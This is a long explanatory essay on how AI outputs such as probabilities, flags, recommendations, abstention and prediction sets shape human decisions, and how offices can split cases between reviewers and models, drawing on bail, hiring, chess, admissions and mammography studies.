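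The other method, difference-in-discontinuities, uses only cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but only the defendant with 13 got the recommendation. After the law took effect, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. Some of this gap had other causes, because the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, and more of the defendants just above the cut-off had an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before June 2011, and the gap in lenient bail was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

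Even this estimate is an upper bound, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had been deciding without it, the law gave them a prediction and a recommendation at the same time, and the 6.2 points would include the effects of both.

To correct for this, Albright used the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that cut-off changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and by 9.9 points after it. If judges who heard the label responded to it the same way in both periods, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 / 9.9). Hearing the label for the first time could therefore have mattered only in the other 20%. Albright calculates that the label's effect at the higher cut-off was at most 8.1 points, 20% of which is 1.6 points.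 That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, so it increased lenient bail by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

The 80% figure is rough because it relies on less than three months of pre-law data and assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs. A simpler check supports the same conclusion. In about 7% of cases, the charge was a misdemeanour and the defendant had no risk factors. Judges could learn almost nothing from the label "low risk" in these cases, but the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

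### Blame or information

The Kentucky law's rule covered everyone at moderate risk, so judges who already knew the risk level learned nothing more from it about a particular defendant. If recommendations worked only by giving people information, the law should have had little effect on those judges.

Albright argues that the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Judges have a reason to be strict, because the public can see the mistake when someone they release is rearrested, but nobody finds out when they detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble. A lenient recommendation weakens that reason, because a judge can say that the state advised the release. A harsh recommendation could have the opposite effect. Albright quotes a school therapist who asked "you're just going to let them go?" in response to the idea of ignoring a high-risk warning.

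The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because court records do not show judges' motives. Judges may also have read the law as guidance on how to weigh detention against the risk of rearrest, and followed it because they respected the legislature. An office that wants its officers to disagree with the advice more often could promise not to punish reasonable departures from it. That would help if officers fear blame, but it would do less if they think the advice is official policy. Advice from a software vendor may carry less weight than advice written into state law.

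### When disagreeing has its own cost

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model blame mathematically. In their model, a person sees a recommendation and also has private information, such as what a claimant said on the phone. Any mistake has its usual consequences, but a mistake made by going against the recommendation brings an extra penalty, which could be an audit, a reprimand or just a stronger feeling of loss.

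In the benefits office, let D be the extra cost to an officer who pays a claim against the advice "stop payment" and later learns that it was irregular. The cost of a miss is then C_FN + D, and the officer stops the payment when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + D)

Here p is the officer's own estimate after considering the advice. Suppose a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a miss, so the office wants officers to stop payments only when p is above 0.80. If D is three times the loss from a miss, the officer's threshold falls to 4 / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.50. An officer who has phoned the claimant and puts p at 0.60 will stop the payment, although the office would be better off paying it. If the advice is "pay" and a wrongful stop against it adds the same extra loss, the threshold rises to 7 / 8 = 0.875.

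McLaughlin and Spiess prove that raising the penalty for going against a recommendation never makes people follow it less often and never improves their decisions. Decisions get worse when people have good reasons to disagree with the recommendation but follow it anyway. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

These proofs assume that, without a recommendation, the person and the designer would agree about how serious each kind of mistake is. Kentucky's legislature apparently thought that the state's judges were too strict. Albright points out that a recommendation can bring decisions closer to the policy when the two sides disagree in this way. An office therefore has to decide whether it wants advice to inform its officers or to change how they weigh mistakes.

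If officers follow "stop payment" too readily, the model implies that the system should usually recommend it less often. The system could also give no recommendation when the right action is unclear. Replacing the recommendation with a score may not be enough, because a doctor may treat a high score as an instruction to order a test.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) reports a later online experiment that tested whether the best choice for a system acting alone is also the best advice. Each of 1,083 people made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the system knew only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

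| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The system's best choice if it decided alone | 76.2% |
| The same, but with no advice on some personality types | 78.8% |
| The best choice for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Designed for sales and communications applicants, with no advice on some types | 80.1% |

The most successful system ignored engineers when working out its advice. Most type E applicants in sales and communications were bad, so it recommended against hiring anyone of type E. This was wrong for the engineers, but participants already knew engineers were good and often overruled it. Advice designed for the decisions people found hard was more useful than advice designed to be right as often as possible.

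Participants had a chart showing how job and personality type determined whether an applicant was good, and the designers knew exactly what participants could see. A benefits office would first have to find out which claims its officers already judge well. It might learn that officers rarely miss duplicate claims and need help mainly with undeclared income.

### "Call the police" or "flagged for risk of violence"

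An office could also keep the same output and change only its wording. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 test of this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was African-American or white, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

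One group received no AI advice. The others received advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained either to be unbiased or to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation to call for police or medical help, or a flag for risk of violence that appeared only when the model favoured calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent, so the flag gave essentially the same information as the recommendation.

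The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means race or religion made no difference, and 1.54 means the odds were 54% higher for an African-American man than for a white man.

| | Clinicians, African-American | Clinicians, Muslim | Non-experts, African-American | Non-experts, Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
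| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Clinicians had more relevant experience than non-experts, but the biased recommendations still affected them.

The flags seem to have prevented this partly by making the advice less influential overall. When an unbiased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. With an unbiased flag, the ratio was 1.57. Non-experts' odds rose by a factor of 2.87 with an unbiased recommendation but did not change significantly with a flag. An office that replaces recommendations with flags may therefore reduce the harm from a bad model but also lose some of the benefit of a good one. Clinicians followed unbiased flags but not biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model may have called for the police so often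 that clinicians found it unreasonable.

The experiment is probably better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size. The summaries stated each man's race openly, and some described him as a practising Muslim, which may have made participants more careful than a name or an accent would have. Participants were also answering an online survey, so a bad choice could not hurt anyone. For clinicians who saw a biased flag, the 95% confidence interval for the race ratio is 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the 1.54 found for recommendations, so biased flags may still have some effect.

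### Named moves and alerts in chess

Advice can also affect later decisions. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe an experiment on this in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, the system showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

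Named moves improved the immediate decision more than alerts did. But in the moves that followed, players who received a named move made more mistakes, took longer and struggled to regain their rhythm. After an alert, players thought for longer and played better in later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none. Alerts gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of named moves, while weaker players gained less from alerts.

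Poulidis and colleagues think that players put in less effort after a named move and were less prepared for what came next. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the moves without calculating. The named moves may also have led to positions that the players did not understand. In another chess study, *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that the best move assumes the best follow-up, which a human player may not find.

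A benefits office may see a similar decline, depending on the work. Stopping one claimant's payment does not make the next claimant's file harder to read, so an unfamiliar position is less of a concern when officers handle separate claims. But a single claim may take weeks and involve phone calls, payslips and an appeal. An officer who stopped a payment only because the system recommended it may struggle to explain the decision when the claimant calls. An alert has a clearer advantage in that kind of work, if officers have time to investigate. Poulidis and colleagues accept that naming an action is better when speed matters most, as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

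### A score that barely affected decisions

Some outputs have little influence on experts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the predicted probability of admission. The researchers had trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data and randomly chose which model's score officers saw.

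The experiment did not show officers the uncertainty in its predictions, which came from differences between the models. For 73% of applicants, the models gave different scores, and the average gap in those cases was about two points on the ten-point scale. Showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not significantly different from zero.

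Lee and colleagues can rule out an average effect larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect that an applicant would care about.

The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and did not use it as a cut-off at any stage. Officers also had essays, recommendation letters and their own experience. These conditions may explain why the score had less influence than Kentucky's recommendation, but the experiment did not vary them. Officers may have ignored the score, or used it but discounted small differences. Either would protect applicants from the effects of arbitrary modelling choices, but if officers ignored the score, the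 university gained little by showing it.

### Showing nothing in some cases

An uncertain output can be worse than no output. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described a study in which people read chest X-rays less accurately with AI help than without it when the AI was uncertain. They gave the AI's output too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading even though both came from the same image.

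The second mistake can have a large effect when the base rate is low. Suppose 2% of claims have an irregularity. An officer notices that a claim does not match the payroll record and correctly puts the probability of an irregularity at 0.30. The model also gives the claim 0.30, for the same reason. If the officer treats these as two separate pieces of evidence, combining them gives a probability of 0.90, when the correct answer is still 0.30.

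The system could avoid this by showing nothing when its output would add little, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining might annoy people or make them trust the remaining advice less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how 455 people responded. Participants made eight personal finance decisions, choosing an answer before seeing any advice from the AI. For some participants, the system gave no advice on two decisions. All participants received advice on the last two, where the researchers measured how often they switched to the recommended answer.

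Among the roughly 30% of people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline more than it created new trust. When people in the first group started with a wrong answer, their acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session if they received advice every time, but went from 61% to 67% with abstention. This group also found the task less demanding with abstention, although that accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the effect on acceptance.

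The study did not test whether abstaining in uncertain cases leads to better decisions. Wolczynski and colleagues withheld advice at random, even though they told participants that the system would advise when its input was useful. The advice was also always sound, so accepting it could not make an answer worse. In a real office, some advice will be wrong, and accepting advice more often could do harm. The "experts" were people who thought highly of their own skills, and the effect did not depend on how accurate their first answers were.

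An office that uses abstention also has to explain to its officers what a blank screen means. If they read it as "nothing wrong here", it has the same effect as a recommendation to pay.

### Showing several possible answers

When there are more than two possible answers, a system can show all the plausible ones. For a claim that looks wrong, the screen might list "duplicate" and "honest mistake" but leave out "undeclared income". A common method, conformal prediction, starts with a target, such as including the right answer 90% of the time. It then uses past cases with known answers to work out how many possibilities to include. Uncertain cases get longer lists, so the length of a list is a sign of uncertainty.

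Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested such lists in a randomised trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. People were more accurate with lists whose length varied than with fixed-length lists that included the right answer equally often. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that for easy images the lists were no better than showing the model's top answer, and sometimes worse. The lists helped most with images unlike the model's training data, especially when the lists were short.

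In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, a study with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) found that people did better when they had to choose from the model's list of answers than when they could choose any answer. This restriction may work well for labelling images, but a benefits officer who cannot choose an answer outside the list cannot correct the model when the right answer is missing, which is when a claimant most needs the review.

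The 90% target is also an average over all claims, so the lists could include the right answer 95% of the time for most claimants but only 60% of the time for recent movers. The method adds little for a yes-or-no question, because a list containing both "irregular" and "in order" gives no advice.

### Calibrated scores that still mislead

Even a rational person who is shown a calibrated probability may be unable to use it well, as Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. This is because calibration does not take into account the person's own information.

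In an invented example, a system gives 100 claims a score of 0.30 and another 100 a score of 0.60. An officer notes whether each file looks odd before seeing its score.

| | Looks odd | Looks fine | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.30 | 28 of 40 irregular (70%) | 2 of 60 irregular (3%) | 30 of 100 |
| Score of 0.60 | 16 of 40 irregular (40%) | 44 of 60 irregular (73%) | 60 of 100 |

Although the scores are perfectly calibrated, odd-looking files with the lower score are more likely to be irregular than those with the higher score. This could happen if the odd-looking files at 0.30 contain altered payslips, which officers notice but the model cannot detect. Those at 0.60 might mostly belong to people who have just moved house, whose muddled paperwork both looks odd and raises the score. If the office stops payment when the probability of irregularity is above 0.50, the right decision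 could be to stop payment on the odd-looking files at 0.30 and pay those at 0.60, but a sensible officer would do the opposite.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that data like these can exist for many ways of weighing mistakes. They also prove that if a higher score always means a higher probability among cases about which the person is equally confident, there is always a best policy under which higher scores deserve more trust. One way to meet this condition is to calibrate the score separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the odd-looking files would then show 0.70 and 0.40 instead of 0.30 and 0.60.

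To do this, the office would have to record officers' views before they saw the score, and then learn the true outcome for enough claims of each kind. The theorem shows that calibrated scores can mislead people, but not how often they do. An office could start with the files its officers found suspicious and check whether irregularities become more common as the score rises.

### What each form is good for

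For the benefits office, showing a probability and a flag is likely a better default than recommending "stop payment", because officers have time to ask for a payslip and often have information about a claimant that the model lacks. A recommendation makes more sense when the office has openly decided how to weigh the two mistakes and wants its officers to apply that policy consistently.

| Form | Good for | How it fails |
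|---|---|---|
| Probability | Weighing the consequences of each case; applying different thresholds to different actions | People may ignore it, count the same evidence twice or treat a high number as an instruction |
| Category, such as "high risk" | Quick reading when only a few levels matter | Hides differences within a category and exaggerates those at the cut-off |
| Flag or alert | Directing attention while leaving the action open | Weakens the influence of good models too; needs time and skill |
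| Recommendation | Urgent action; applying an agreed policy consistently | People may follow it to avoid blame, even when they have good reasons to disagree |
| No output in some cases | Avoiding distraction when the model has little to add | People may read silence as approval; less experienced people may miss the help |
| List of possible answers | Questions with many answers, especially unfamiliar cases | May leave out the right answer; adds little to yes-or-no questions |

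## Deciding which cases go to a person

The benefits office cannot have an officer read every claim, because 10,000 claims a month at twenty minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. It could let the model decide some claims alone and send the rest to officers, which is called selective automation. Which claims should go to an officer depends on what the officer is meant to contribute.

### What the reviewer is for

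Policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely explain what they want that person to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine possible reasons for including a person. The most familiar is correction, which can mean fixing a factual error, adapting a generally sound answer to one person's circumstances, or counteracting a bias.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, then took money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of accusations that a person had reviewed. An error rate of 44% is still a serious problem, and the reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much they helped.

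The other reasons for human review have less to do with accuracy. A person can explain a decision so that the claimant can contest it, or treat the claimant with a respect that an automatic decision would lack. A person can also take responsibility, slow a system down, stop it when it fails, or help claimants deal with it. Some reviewers are there mainly to show that somebody checked, and others to preserve jobs.

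In the benefits office, these purposes lead to different choices about which claims an officer should see:

| Purpose | Claims for an officer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Those an officer is likely to decide better than the model |
| Dignity and reasons | Every claim where the office intends to stop payment, even if the model is nearly always right |
| Appeal | Every claim where the claimant disputes the outcome |
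| Accountability | Those where the officer has the time, information and authority to change the outcome |
| Stopping a broken system | No fixed set, but someone must watch the totals and be able to halt all stops |

A reviewer may also end up taking the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system, at the operator's expense.

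One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed the accident on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading operators relied on instead was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures of human review are often outside the reviewer's control, and that the law should assign responsibility without making scapegoats of reviewers.

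### When an advised person beats the AI

Crootof and colleagues argue that pairing a person with an AI creates a new system with its own kinds of failure, so it is a trap to assume that the pair will combine the strengths of both. Whether the pair is more accurate than the AI alone depends on how the person handles the AI's advice.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions. Let p_H be the share of cases that the person would get right alone, and p_AI the share that the AI gets right. Let g be how often the person takes good advice after starting with a wrong answer, and b how often they take bad advice after starting with a right one. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, then

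accuracy with advice = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − b) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × g

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the person is right and rejects bad advice, and the third covers cases where the person is wrong but takes good advice. The formula assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong.

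Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. The person takes good advice half the time and bad advice 30% of the time. The three terms are then 72%, 5.6% and 9%, which add up to 86.6%. The advice helps the person, but the office would do better to use the AI alone.

To find the break-even point, subtract the AI's own accuracy from the formula. The advised person does better than the AI when

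p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − b) > (1 − p_H) × p_AI × (1 − g)

The left side is the share of cases where the person corrects the AI, and the right side is the share where the person overturns a right answer. In 1,000 cases, the person in the example corrects 56 of the AI's 100 errors but overturns 90 of its 900 right answers. The catch rate, or share of wrong outputs that the person overturns, is therefore 56%, and the false-override rate, or share of right outputs that the person overturns, is 10%.

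The same rule can be written with these two rates:

catch rate / false-override rate > p_AI / (1 − p_AI)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers correct its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they overturn its right ones. Here the ratio is only 5.6. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the ratio must be more than 99, so even a reviewer who caught every error could overturn only about 1% of the right answers before review added more errors than it removed. This rule counts all errors equally, so an office that considers a wrongful stop four times as bad as a miss should give wrongful stops four times the weight when it compares its reviewers' corrections with their mistakes.

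Berger and colleagues measured how people handle AI advice, using ten existing datasets of over 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of cases, the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% of cases, the AI was wrong and the person's first answer was right. People kept their answer in 80% of those.

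On these averages, people corrected the AI in about 10 cases out of every 100 and wrongly overruled it in about 14. They would have been right about 69% of the time alone and 73.5% with advice, compared with 77% for the AI. In some datasets, though, people with advice were more accurate than the AI.

A 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on human–AI combinations, by Vaccaro and colleagues, had found much the same. Berger and colleagues cite it as evidence that advice tends to improve people's decisions. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, cite it as finding that combinations typically fail to achieve complementarity, which means outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. A vendor who compares advised officers only with unadvised ones can therefore report an improvement even if the advised officers make worse decisions than the AI would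 alone.

### Judging separately

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the two judgements apart. A person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, also without seeing the AI's answer, breaks the tie. When both people are equally accurate and all errors are independent,

accuracy of separate judging = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

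With the same person and AI as before, this comes to 72% + 6.4% + 14.4%, or 92.8%.

This arrangement overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it is more accurate than the AI alone if they correct its errors more often than they overrule its correct answers. That happens when the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of each person's odds. People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so two of them improve on any AI with odds below 16 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 94%.

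| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 80% |
| Person with AI advice | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Separate judging with a tie-breaker | 92.8% | 95.7% |
| AI alone | 90% | 99% |

Both arrangements become more accurate with the better AI, but neither is as accurate as the AI alone. The two people would each have to be right about 91% of the time to help an AI that is right 99% of the time.

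Separate judging was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI explained its answers, separate judging still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all from a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were barely better than chance at this, so a second person was little use as a tie-breaker. Separate judging also costs more, because a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases. An office could give this role to its most experienced staff, since a stronger tie-breaker produced much better results.

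The independence assumption fails if people and the AI find the same cases difficult, because a second person will then often repeat the AI's mistake. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, although people were right in about 69% of cases overall. With that pattern, separate judging would be right about 77% of the time on average, roughly the same as the AI alone.

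Byun and Wilder found that people's errors in forecasting and social science were positively correlated with those of large language models. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder also proved that someone unsure of an AI's quality is guaranteed to gain from it if its errors are negatively correlated with their own and its predictions are at least somewhat related to the truth. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI and a less accurate person, which moves the arrangement closer to automation.

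Separate judging also gives less protection from a faulty model. When the AI was wrong, separate judging produced the right answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw the AI's advice did. It was more accurate overall because the AI was usually right. An office worried mainly that its model treats some claimants badly may reasonably prefer an arrangement that is less accurate on average but catches more of the model's mistakes.

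### Finding the cases where people help

An alternative to involving a person in every case is to send people only the cases they would judge better than the AI. Computer scientists call this algorithmic triage or learning to defer. The system uses past cases to estimate how well the model and a person would each do on a new case, then assigns the case to one of them.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) point out that methods for deciding which cases go to a person usually treat people's accuracy as fixed, although people may change their beliefs and effort when they see different cases or different advice. In a version dated August 2026, they propose accounting for these changes with a single function, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x.

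The AI alone is right with probability x if it answers yes and 1 − x if it answers no, so its accuracy is the larger of the two when it gives the likelier answer. The office should send a case to a person if V(x) is at least this large, and automate it otherwise. A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could always follow it. Automation therefore improves accuracy only when people use the AI's information badly.

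To estimate V, Agarwal and colleagues ran an online experiment in July 2024 in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, which was then a leading model and had no internet access. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 0.50, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could do no better than chance. When the probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

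People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its probability was 0.50, but this made their own information only slightly worse. The main problem was overconfidence in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, by contrast, professional radiologists put too little weight on the AI but were not overconfident about their own readings. An office should therefore measure which of these errors its own officers make before it tries to correct them.

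Agarwal and colleagues then used V to predict how five policies would perform, and tested the policies on new participants in September 2024. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without AI help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
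| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The least accurate prediction was for people without AI help, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people. Triage methods that rely on data from unaided people would have done worse. They would have predicted 61% accuracy for statements at the lowest of the three levels, where participants were right 73% of the time, the same figure predicted from V.

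The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, and people needed about 55% less time than when they decided everything. Showing them the AI's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from dividing the work between people and the AI, which suggests that an office should decide who handles each case before it puts much effort into designing the screen.

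People can add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues combined their estimate of V with probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for 5,000 of the statements. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw Sol's probability and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

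These figures are based on the assumption that people would respond to Sol as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o. They may also understate Sol's accuracy, because Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

A benefits office can estimate V for its own officers if they see calibrated scores and the office later learns the true outcomes. Suppose officers correctly judge whether a claim is irregular for 85% of claims scored near 0.30. The model alone would be right about 70% of the time by treating them all as in order, so officers improve accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Among claims scored near 0.02, the model is right 98% of the time by paying, and officers would probably introduce more errors than they removed, so the office could pay those claims automatically. Automatically stopping a claim scored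 at 0.98 would be just as accurate, but the claimant would lose money without anyone having considered their circumstances. The office could therefore still send every proposed stop to an officer.

### Letting AI assign radiologists

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the second group, the AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

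Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

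The trial mainly tested whether AI support led to many more cancers appearing between screenings. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit set in advance, but did not show that AI lowered the rate.

Radiologists also had much less to read. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of scans went to a single reader, which means about 110 readings for every 100 scans instead of 200, a 45% reduction. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the measured reduction as 44.2%. The hospitals used the AI's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each scan, so a person still read every scan. But the AI also marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much the sorting and the marking each contributed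 to the additional cancers found.

Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to separate judging. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. A scan went to a joint discussion if the AI's score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The case for keeping a radiologist on every scan therefore has to rest on false alarms, rare failures and what patients want, as well as on the number of cancers found.

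### When AI is far ahead

The accuracy gap between AI and the reviewer can be much larger than in mammography. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty-one generalist doctors got 19.9% right, but they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*).

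Physicians with those aids would probably do better. But even if they got 40% of such cases right and the system got 85%, a reviewing physician would find it very hard to improve on the system's diagnoses. If errors were independent, only the physician would be right in 6% of cases, and only the system in 51%. To match the system's accuracy, even a physician who never gave up a correct diagnosis would have to accept the system's diagnosis in about 88% of the cases where only the system was right.

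Microsoft's test used interactive exercises based on published cases. A physician treating a real patient may know something that changes the right decision without changing the diagnosis. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assumes blood transfusions are available when it calculates the risk of a treatment. A physician who knows that the patient refuses transfusions for religious reasons should question the result. A hospital might reasonably rely on the AI for the diagnosis and have physicians concentrate on whether the AI's assumptions fit the patient.

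### Spending a fixed review budget

Most offices have a fixed number of staff hours, so they must choose among claims that would all benefit from a check. The value of a check is the expected harm it prevents. Suppose again that a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 0.80. Suppose also that an officer who checks a claim always finds the truth.

| Score | Without a check, the office | Expected harm prevented by a check, in misses |
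|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | pays | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | pays | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | pays | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | pays or stops | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | stops | 0.20 |

Checking a claim is most valuable when its score is near the threshold. A developer who sends officers the claims where the model is "least certain", meaning those near 0.50, will choose the wrong ones in this office. If a miss were nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, the threshold would be 0.10, and the best claims to check would be near that score.

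The office should then adjust for the amount of money involved, how good officers are at judging each kind of claim, and how long a check takes. If an officer can settle a claim at 0.30 in five minutes by looking at a payslip, the check prevents 0.06 misses per minute. An hour-long check of a claim at 0.80 prevents only about 0.013 per minute, so the officer should do the quick check first. A check prevents nothing if officers are no better than the model at judging that kind of claim.

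Some reviews should also measure how well the model works. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, studied how to divide human checks between several groups of cases in order to estimate an average for each. The ideal number of checks in a group is proportional to

√(importance × remaining variance / cost per check)

The remaining variance is how much the true answers still vary after accounting as well as possible for the AI's predictions. If two types of claim are equally important and take equally long to check, but one has four times the remaining variance, it should get twice as many checks, so 300 checks would be split 200 and 100. If that type also takes four times as long to check, both types should get the same number.

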